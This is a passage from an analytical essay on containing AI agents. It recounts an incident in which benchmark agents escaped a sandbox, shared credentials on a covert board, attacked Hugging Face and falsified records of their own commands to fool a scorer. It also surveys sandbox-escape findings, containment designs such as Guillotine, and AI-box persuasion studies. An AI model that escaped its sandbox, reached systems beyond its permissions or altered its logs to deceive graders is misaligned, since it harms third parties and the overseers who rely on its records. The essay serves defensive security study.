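Just after midnight on 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt service went online, agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the public internet, which was another failure of correctness. That afternoon they also started a new message board, this time without the shared credential, by writing messages into folder names. Folder names were another channel of the kind Lampson described, and removing the credential had not closed it.

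On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers, so the container boundary had failed as well. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent went through the package service instead. The network controls had met their specification, but Mediation was false for the system as a whole because the agent could bypass them through the service.

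An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets and later to run the agents' commands. They went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

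Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system and says Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own computers exposed the company's part in this. Agents running a different internal model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to become administrators again. In another run, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out onto the machine the service ran on. According to Green, the flaw was weeks old and OpenAI had not patched it when it rebuilt the service. Both are failures of Persistence.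 Because of the leftover keys, a new run no longer started from the position the designers had analysed. Publication of the flaw made the boundary easier to break, although the boundary itself had not changed. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI made its role public the following day.

### Who took part, and why

OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had been doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at the company for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not read all of this themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which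 they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised that it was outside their task.

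Most of the agents that joined the board had tasks they could not do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Some of these are probably impossible because the flaw does not permit an attack. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

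The transcripts suggest that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they believed would check their methods, although OpenAI describes the attack more or less as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

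A designer trying to predict this hazard would have struggled to guess that a test-taking agent had that motive for attacking another company. This is one reason to prefer a boundary that does not depend on guessing the component's motives. The agents also took steps that made little sense for them individually. Some ran experiments to give the others information, even though this was likely to ruin their own task.

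The same worry about the scorer led agents to tamper with records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the instances the researchers noticed were small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it handed over. A component that can edit its own operating records weakens the safety case even if it never leaves the sandbox.

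OpenAI says that the internal model behind most of the attack had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. In some training tasks, agents earned reward for solutions they reached by exploring off-limits parts of the system, and such exploration became more frequent during one training run. The leak in the sandbox therefore helped produce a model that was better at finding leaks. Retraining does not weaken the case for the drone's fence, because the network has no route past it, but training could weaken the case for OpenAI's sandbox, which did have a way out.

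### The confused deputy

The package service had its own permission to use the internet, and the agents got out by getting it to use that permission on their behalf. Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Hardy's example was a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

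The compiler held authority from two sources, its owner and its customer, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Nobody had broken through a boundary, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. Hardy's remedy was the capability, the same kind of token that seL4 uses. If a customer has to hand over the right to write to a file together with its name, a customer without that right cannot direct the compiler to write there.

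Coding agents create many opportunities for this sort of confusion, because they write files on a developer's computer that other programs then read. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security, describes seven findings across four tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote only where it had permission. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor extension, then loaded what the agent had written as settings or carried it out as instructions, with the user's privileges.

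In another finding, a sandbox blocked only a list of known dangers, so it allowed any danger missing from the list. One tool let certain commands run without approval because their names sounded harmless, although a command's options can change what it does. Several of the tools could send requests to a background service with wide powers over the machine, and the service would do things that the agent could not do directly.

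Pillar sells a product that watches for this type of handoff, so it has an interest in making the problem sound general, but the flaws were real. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches while Google downgraded its two findings. Google's reason, according to Cohen and colleagues, was that the flaws are hard to exploit, since an attacker has to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That is a fair point about how often attacks will succeed, but it gives much less support to the claim that the sandbox protects the user whatever the agent does.

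The fault here is in the Channels premise. The designers traced the paths out of the agent's process only as far as the project folder, but the hazard came from the programs that read that folder. Claude Code's sandbox also lets the agent write in the working directory. To rely on the claim that the agent cannot affect the rest of the machine, a developer has to know which programs open those files and what they do with them. The set of programs will change whenever the user installs a new extension.

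Web pages can have the same problem. Parameter Labs found a flaw in ChatGPT that OpenAI has since fixed (Willison, 2026). ChatGPT displays model-written pages in a restricted frame. Code in the frame could send a message that made the surrounding page insert content without those restrictions. An attacker could use this to read the private data of a signed-in user who opened a shared link.

CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it has authority to do there, which designers of agents often conflate. In its example, a gym's agent had permissions that specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. A sandbox can control which resources an agent reaches, but controlling what it does with them requires permissions that specify the person, the action and the object.

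### Skill and effort

A sandbox is part of a system's structure, but the evidence that it holds is not always structural. For seL4, a proof connects the design to the code. For an ordinary container or virtual machine, the main evidence is usually an operating record: people have attacked it for years, and vendors have fixed the flaws those attacks revealed. Most of that record comes from human attackers, so it is evidence that the remaining flaws were too hard or too tedious for the people who looked.

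An unproved boundary therefore holds only up to some level of skill and effort. To claim that it will contain a particular learned component, a developer has to show that the component is below that level. This requires behavioural evidence of the component's capabilities, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which found in a test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine does not contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

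Such evidence goes out of date with each new model. When Willison released an experimental sandbox for running Python code, he reported only that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of it. That result is limited to the attempts GPT-5.5 made, so a developer who switches to a stronger model has to test again.

Effort matters as much as skill. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 escapes a certain sandbox, and that runs are independent. A developer who tests it with 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no escape. If the developer then launches 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86%. If the agents are isolated from one another, we would expect two to escape. If they share a message board, the first to escape can tell the rest how, and the number that escape depends mainly on how many agents read the board.

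OpenAI's incident resembles the second case. Agents shared credentials and working methods, and later runs picked up what earlier ones had left behind. A capability test of one agent working alone for a few hours would have underestimated the attacker that the sandbox faced. A safety case needs figures for the whole population of agents over the whole period in which they can pass things on.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are also circular. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its new model could break into computers, but whether the sandbox was strong enough for the test depended on that same ability. A developer in this position can build for the worst case, as the seL4 researchers did when they treated all other software as malicious. Otherwise the developer has to extrapolate from weaker models and should leave a wide margin for error.

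Some claims about sandboxes hold however capable the agent inside is. Willison quotes Anthropic's observation that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it. A hosted sandbox from the software company Deno applies this idea by giving the code inside only a placeholder for each secret. A proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real secret when a request goes to an approved address. The agent might still attack the proxy, which holds the real secrets. It can also use a secret without reading it, because the proxy will attach the secret to any request bound for the approved address, so the proxy may become a confused deputy.

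Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It says that model training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. An old argument for a sandbox may have been sound for the agent and permissions of its time but still be a poor guide to the present ones.

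### Lapses, or a limit of isolation

Many security specialists were unimpressed by the agents' feat. Dominic White of Orange Cyberdefense thought the agents got through because of embarrassingly basic flaws, and that AI brilliance had little to do with it (Van Rooyen, 2026, *'Really embarrassing'*). Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought a freely available model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote.

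There are good reasons to think this. Sharing one credential among agents that were meant to be isolated from each other was a basic security mistake, as was leaving a known Linux flaw unpatched around software trained to find flaws. Staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the runs continue. Anthropic's failure was even simpler. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations' systems. The prompts said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, it did have access. Claude did not escape from any containment, and it got into the systems by basic means such as weak passwords.

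Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), however, reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's case gives this view some support, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package service, including a new one within about two days of the rebuild. Even if Ptacek is right that a weaker model could have escaped from this sandbox, a competent sandbox might not have stopped the stronger one. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September, after the July repairs. Green, apparently describing the same case, writes that the agent had used the internet's address-lookup system to contact a chatbot and that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal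 model.

OpenAI's own plans combine isolation with other measures. It has removed the package service from this research environment, put risky workloads in virtual machines and added a second layer of network controls, which protects more if the two layers do not fail for the same reasons. It is also expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning and changing how it trains them, and it has tried to measure how much the models' tendency to attack infrastructure depends on their instructions.

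Whether better isolation would be enough depends largely on what the agent is for. ExploitGym could in principle run on machines with no network connection, with every package copied over beforehand. That would be inconvenient, but the safety argument could then rest on the absence of a connection instead of on how well a restricted connection resists attack. A proved kernel would not have been enough by itself, because it would still have delivered the agents' requests to the package service.

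Many useful agents need the paths that this solution removes. Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another on the message board, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He points out that email, Slack and shared documents could fill the package service's role for personal assistants run by different people, and that a hijacked assistant passing its instructions on to the next would have the ingredients of a worm. Each assistant's sandbox could work perfectly throughout, because its owner wants it to read and send messages.

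## Proposals for containing very capable AI

OpenAI and Anthropic do not rely on the sandbox alone, since they also train and monitor their agents. Some researchers have asked whether a developer could rely mainly on containment for a far more capable system whose goals nobody knows. This is Lampson's confinement problem, except that the confined program may be better at finding channels than the people confining it.

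### Requirements for a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) surveys ways to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above the human level across most tasks, while researchers test it. Like OpenAI's cyber evaluations, such tests are circular, because researchers can't run them safely without already knowing what the tests are meant to reveal.

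Their example is an AI trained only to score highly at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, so a good enough AI could set its score to the largest number the game can store, 2^31 − 1. If the software around the game copies the score into a wider format, the AI could get an even higher score by breaking out of the simulated console and running code on the server. Each escape would raise its score, even though its goal has nothing to do with servers or people.

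Babcock and colleagues give six requirements for a container. It should block unintended communication channels, including radio interference from the hardware and deleted files left on a disk. It should keep the AI away from logs and debugging tools, so that a programmer who inspects a run sees the computation that actually took place. It should have tripwires, run-time checks that the AI is operating correctly, which the AI cannot remove or study closely. Runs should be exactly repeatable, the hardware should return to a clean state after each test, and tests that share hardware should be unable to pass information to one another. OpenAI's cyber evaluations in 2026 fell short of the requirements for channels, resetting and isolation between tests.

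No available software met all six requirements in 2016, and each mechanism had a known weakness. A program in a memory-safe language should be unable to open a network connection unless its code asks for one, but such programs usually call libraries written in unsafe languages. An air gap, which means having no network connection, does not protect the logs, and developers may bridge it to work around a technical problem. Researchers were still finding vulnerabilities in operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend several layers, with detectors in the outer ones so that developers can shut the AI down before it gets through them all. They say it is critical to defend the AI's outputs, because an attack through an output can bypass several layers at once.

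Containment proposals are meant to support the claim that researchers can safely test an AI of unknown ability and motives and trust the records. This claim requires the Channels premise to list everything the hardware emits, Correctness to hold for at least one layer that the AI cannot bypass, and Persistence to hold from one test to the next. The claim does not cover what happens after release. Babcock and colleagues expect an AI that knows about a test to try to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested. A container can ensure that the log accurately records what the AI did in the test, but only evidence about the AI's behaviour can show whether it would do the same outside.

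### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a more drastic container for models that could threaten humanity by accident or malice. They assume that the model is malicious and studies its sandbox for a way out. The safety claim is that the model will not find one, or that people can shut it down if it does.

Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores, whereas an ordinary hypervisor shares cores and caches with its guests. Model cores run only the model's code, hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor, and each group has its own caches and main memory. No wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, but private wires let a hypervisor core halt a model core, read and change its memory, wipe its caches or cut its power. This design is close to Rushby's original arrangement of separate boxes, and it removes most of the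 shared hardware that cache attacks need.

The hardware also stops the model from creating new executable code once it is running, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement. This barrier is weaker than it sounds for a language model, because the model can write itself new instructions as ordinary text, and any interpreter already loaded on the model cores could run programs that the hardware treats as data.

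To use a disk, a network card or a graphics processor, the model writes a request into memory it shares with the hypervisor and then interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor checks the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared memory. Mickens and colleagues call each of these channels a port, and the hypervisor grants ports as capabilities. Because everything the model sends or receives crosses a port, the hypervisor can log it all.

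Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be formally proved correct, as seL4 was. They expect it to be fairly simple because it never shares a core with the model. But it has to operate every device, so the graphics processor's driver has to be trusted too, as it does on seL4.

The harder problem is deciding which requests are reasonable. Guillotine passes its observations to a misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box but include in the trusted computing base. They suggest filters on prompts and responses, or methods that read and alter the model's internal activity as it computes an answer. These methods judge content, and most depend on machine learning. The hardware can ensure that the detector receives every observation and that the model cannot tamper with the detector. Showing that the detector recognises dangerous messages requires behavioural evidence,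 and the detector may be nearly as opaque as the model.

If the detector raises an alarm, Guillotine can move from its standard setting to any of five stricter ones. "Probation" restricts the model's ports or adds logging. "Severed" closes every port but leaves the model's cores running so that people can examine them. "Offline" cuts the power and disconnects the cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them by hand, and "immolation" destroys the installation by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse. The software can tighten the isolation by itself but never relax it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving them.

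Seven administrators share control of these isolation settings. Any three can tighten the isolation, but it takes five to relax it. A model that had manipulated four of them could not get itself released, and the other three could still cut it off. If it manipulated a fifth, it could relax the isolation and block any vote to restore it. The rule protects well if the model has to win the administrators over one at a time, but much less well if all seven read the same persuasive message.

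The last layer is legal, because the other layers don't help if the owner runs the model on ordinary machines. Mickens and colleagues want governments to require that potentially dangerous models run on Guillotine. Regulators would check the hardware and software remotely and inspect the buildings in person, much as inspectors verify compliance with nuclear weapons treaties. Companies that complied would face less liability for harm.

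Guillotine gives the Channels and Mediation premises better structural support than any ordinary sandbox does, provided that manufacturers build the chips as designed and nobody adds a cable. *Airlock* (2026) aims to provide part of this support using features that Arm, AMD and Intel processors already have. It puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines whose memory even the host's operating system cannot read, so the supervisor can keep enforcing its policy after the agent has taken over the host. In both designs, the Sufficiency premise depends on whoever writes the policy or builds the detector.

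### Oracles and the people who consult them

Most of Guillotine's ports could stay closed if the model only had to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyse such a system, which they call an oracle AI and which acts in the world only by answering. They judge that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

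The safety claim for an oracle is that an AI that can only answer questions cannot use its abilities against anyone. This holds only if the AI can affect the world solely through its answers, which a design like Guillotine might support. It also requires that whatever people do with the answers is safe, which isolation cannot support. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle to design a drug. The oracle returns a formula, a chemist makes the compound, and doctors give it to patients. If the formula is poisonous, through error or malice, isolating the oracle does not protect the patients.

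This is Lampson's other danger, a confined service that does its job badly. The hospital could ignore the formula, but then it would have no reason to run the oracle. An oracle is useful because people act on its answers, so a more useful oracle has more influence through this channel.

Some proponents of containment accept this limit. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) formally verify PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out a language model's requests. They represent the model as a procedure that may return any action, and prove that PocketFlow obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. The proof assumes that the model has no other way to affect the world, and it does not cover truthfulness or non-deception. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) similarly treats isolation as one claim and holds that other claims need further evidence.

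A reader might decide to let the AI out, which would be worse than believing a false answer. In 2002, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that this was possible with his "AI-box experiment". In each of two games, he played the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer who thought no AI could persuade them played the gatekeeper. They talked for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper held out. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

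These games show very little. There were only five, a human played the AI, and the gatekeepers had chosen to take part. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers or judge whether it would work on a trained operator with more at stake. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His rules also leave out the more ordinary danger that people accept harmful output from an AI they keep contained. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a molecular factory has not lost, and neither would the hospital's chemist, because neither has agreed to release the AI.

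Controlled experiments on persuasion are better evidence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models persuaded people more effectively than humans with a financial stake in the result, although people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers gave several leading models prompts that allowed lying and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than people it had talked out of one.

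In the second study, however, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at spreading such beliefs. But that instruction works by changing the model's behaviour, so an argument from containment alone cannot rely on it. Neither study tested whether an AI could talk a professional into releasing it, and Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, consider it unclear how easily an oracle's answers could manipulate people. A developer who wants to treat human readers as a reliable safeguard needs evidence that they are one, and the experiments so far suggest they are not.

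### Narrower questions and checkable answers

Babcock and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to restrict what the AI can tell people by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They class this as "heavy" containment, meaning that it severely reduces the AI's usefulness. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a persuasive speech or a hidden program, but it can still be wrong. If the AI wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge design is sound, people could die. The developer also needs a way to check the answer without trusting the AI.

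One proposal is to run a theorem prover inside a strong container. A mathematician outside writes a statement in a formal language, and the AI searches for a proof. A small conventional program then checks every step against fixed rules of logic and releases only the proofs that pass. AI systems can already do serious work under this kind of check. Jack Clark quotes a 2026 report by Physical Superintelligence, whose system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it.

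If the checker is correct, a proven statement follows from the axioms, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. The hospital had no such assurance about its formula. The case for relying mainly on containment is therefore strongest for the theorem prover, although some channels remain open even there.

A theorem has many proofs, so the AI could choose one that hides a message in variable names or needless steps. The developer can prevent this by destroying the proof and reporting only that the checker accepted it, but mathematicians often want the proof more than the verdict. The AI can also signal by withholding proofs. If it could prove any of 20 conjectures, its choice of which ones to prove could encode 2^20 messages, or about a million. Such a code is of little use unless somebody outside knows how to read it. A more practical danger is that the checker has to read the proof file, so the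 AI might exploit a bug to take control of the checker, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service.

The remaining problems are outside the computer. The mathematician may have written a definition wrongly, and the checker will then accept a proof of a statement nobody intended. A true theorem can also be dangerous, for example if its proof contains a fast method for breaking a widely used cipher. The hospital cannot state its question as a theorem, because no set of axioms settles whether a new drug is safe in people.

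Another way to shrink the channel is to control what information the AI receives. An AI trained only on abstract problems in mathematics and science, with no information about people, would plausibly find it hard to manipulate them. But the choice and format of the problems reveal something about whoever wrote them. Developers would also have to give up the convenience of building provers from general language models, whose training data includes a great deal about human psychology. The restriction becomes harder to keep as the tasks become more useful. Medicine requires knowledge of human biology, and chip design requires knowledge of what factories can make and what customers want.

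Armstrong and O'Rorke try to remove the oracle's motive for manipulation. In one of their designs, the system sometimes withholds the oracle's answer from everyone and scores it automatically. The oracle earns reward only on those occasions, so it has nothing to gain from influencing a reader. This works only if the oracle pursues the reward its designers specified. The safety argument therefore depends on the AI's goals again, a dependence that containment was supposed to remove.

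### The computability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and they prove that no such procedure can exist.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then carries out some explicit harmful action.
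3. The new program does harm if T eventually stops on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful action.
4. Harm could therefore determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure solves it.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, which would make predicting its effects at least as hard as the general problem.

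The proof is correct, but it supports their conclusion about containment only because of how they define the word. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". This requires a gate that never refuses anything harmless, so a computer that nobody switches on does not meet the definition, even though it does no harm. The theorem rules out a gate that correctly identifies every program as harmful or harmless, but not one that allows only the programs it can clear and refuses the rest, including many harmless ones.

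Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's researchers, saying the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That would be true if people had to wait indefinitely for a verdict, but a cautious gate can have a deadline and refuse any program it has not cleared in time. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may help in practice, but expect them to leave a small positive error rate. The theorem still allows a designer to ensure that all of those errors are refusals of safe programs.

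*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also objects that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could in principle design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, likewise want the architecture to guarantee that the AI always halts. Both suggestions are sound for a system built that way from the start. They are less useful for coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs, so a better reply in that case is that the gate can refuse any program it cannot clear.

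In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examines the drawbacks of this refusal. A gatekeeper reads AI-written programs and enforces one rule, that a program must never open a certain safe. It admits a program only with a "receipt", which is finite, machine-checkable evidence that the program obeys the rule. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A receipt for it would prove the conjecture, which is still an open problem, so a cautious gatekeeper without a proof has to reject the program.

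A gatekeeper that never clears a harmful program will also fail to clear some harmless ones, however long its rulebook. For example, a program could search for a receipt showing that the gatekeeper has cleared it, and open the safe if it finds one. If the receipt existed, the program would open the safe, so a gatekeeper that makes no mistakes of this kind can't issue it. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it harmless even though the gatekeeper can never clear it. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of n bits fails to clear some harmless program of about n bits. A limit on running time makes every case decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right has to run for nearly as long as the limit.

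In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is fairly good for safety because, although a hostile AI might write such programs, the gatekeeper refuses them. But it also refuses legitimate work that is too complicated to clear. An AI that writes short programs with bounded loops might have few of them refused, while one that maintains a large body of existing software could have most of its changes refused.

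The gate often does not need to predict anything. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes an explicit operation that harms humans. A gate that can recognise that operation can block it when the program attempts it, just as the drone's fence cuts the motors without first working out whether the network will ever reach the boundary. The hospital has a different problem, because its oracle's only operation is to display text, and a poisonous formula looks much like a good one. A faster computer would not help a gate that has no rule for telling them apart, and if the gate refuses every formula it cannot prove harmless, it will refuse them all.

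## Which rules a deterministic gate can enforce

The drone's fence works, while a gate on the hospital's drug formulas would not, because the fence's rule is about position and speed, and a small program can calculate from these whether the drone is following it. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a gate can enforce, based on what the gate can observe and what it can still do once it detects that a violation is coming.

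### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

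Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as doing the checking at those times, the mechanism is 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into GCOS III several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

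Small size is required because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. Anderson's panel had little faith in "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. Every known team had succeeded, and the panel argued that even a team's failure would show only that the system's security was unknown.

Tamper-proofing is a practical problem for AI agents because they can often edit the files and settings that control them. Microsoft runs an agent with access to production systems, and its engineers assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, two of these engineers, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), regard the agent as one tool call away from bypassing any control within its reach.

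### Complete mediation

Complete mediation requires that the monitor always be invoked. To send every action of some kind through a gate, designers have to know all the ways of performing it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule fails if the designer's definition of sending leaves one out.

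Lists of forbidden shell commands are usually incomplete. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

A gate can also check one action and still let a different one happen. Suppose a program tries to open report.txt. The gate confirms that the file is harmless, but an attacker replaces it with a link to the password file before the system opens it. The gate ran, and its result was correct at the time. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

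Claude Code had a similar flaw. When it opens an unfamiliar project, it asks the user whether to trust the code there. Rashidi reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered. Another flaw let a malicious project extract data, such as the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user answered. Anthropic has patched both flaws.

The remedy is to ensure that the action taken is the one the gate checked. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that does this for an agent with permission to mail a summary of a confidential report. The agent supplies a reference to a stored value that nobody can change, and the gate checks this value before software outside the agent passes it to the mail program. The agent therefore cannot show the gate the summary and then mail the full report. If a person has to approve the message, the approval covers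 that exact value and expires after one use. The proofs assume that the gate handles one call at a time, so the guarantee doesn't apply if several run at once.

### Safety and liveness

Once every action passes through the gate, the form of the rule determines whether the gate can enforce it. Schneider showed this in 2000 for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before it takes a forbidden one.

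Let a run be a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let a policy be a condition on the whole set of runs that a program can produce. The monitor sees only the current run, and only as far as the present. For it to enforce a policy, three conditions must hold:

1. The policy judges each run separately. There is a test p such that a set of runs satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true of every run σ in the set.
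2. A violation is permanent. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then p is false for every continuation of τ. The monitor cannot let τ happen in the hope of a later repair, because the program might stop there.
3. A violation shows up in finite time. If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt the program.

A policy that meets all three conditions is called a safety property, though it need not concern physical harm. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

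"Never pay over 100 dollars" is a safety property. If the limit applies to each payment, the gate just compares two numbers. To also stop the agent from paying 60 dollars twice, the gate has to keep a running total. If the rule allows larger payments with the customer's approval, the gate needs a reliable record of approvals that the agent cannot write to. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into gates, never counts the agent's own claims as facts, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the agent to assert that the user has approved a transfer.

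Gates like this already work on routine tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that enforces policies written in Lean on agents in a customer-service benchmark. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. When the gate gave them feedback, their success at the tasks did not change significantly.

When a gate limits how many times each permission can be used, loosening one permission can unexpectedly block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The gate searches a list of permissions in order, and the list has one deletion of B followed by one deletion of A. Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time.

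A gate still cannot enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because any violation is evident after ten seconds. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe.

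A gate cannot enforce "always answer eventually" either, but for a different reason. However long an agent has been silent, it may still answer, so there is no moment at which it has broken the rule. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. Halting the agent does not help, because it then cannot answer. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

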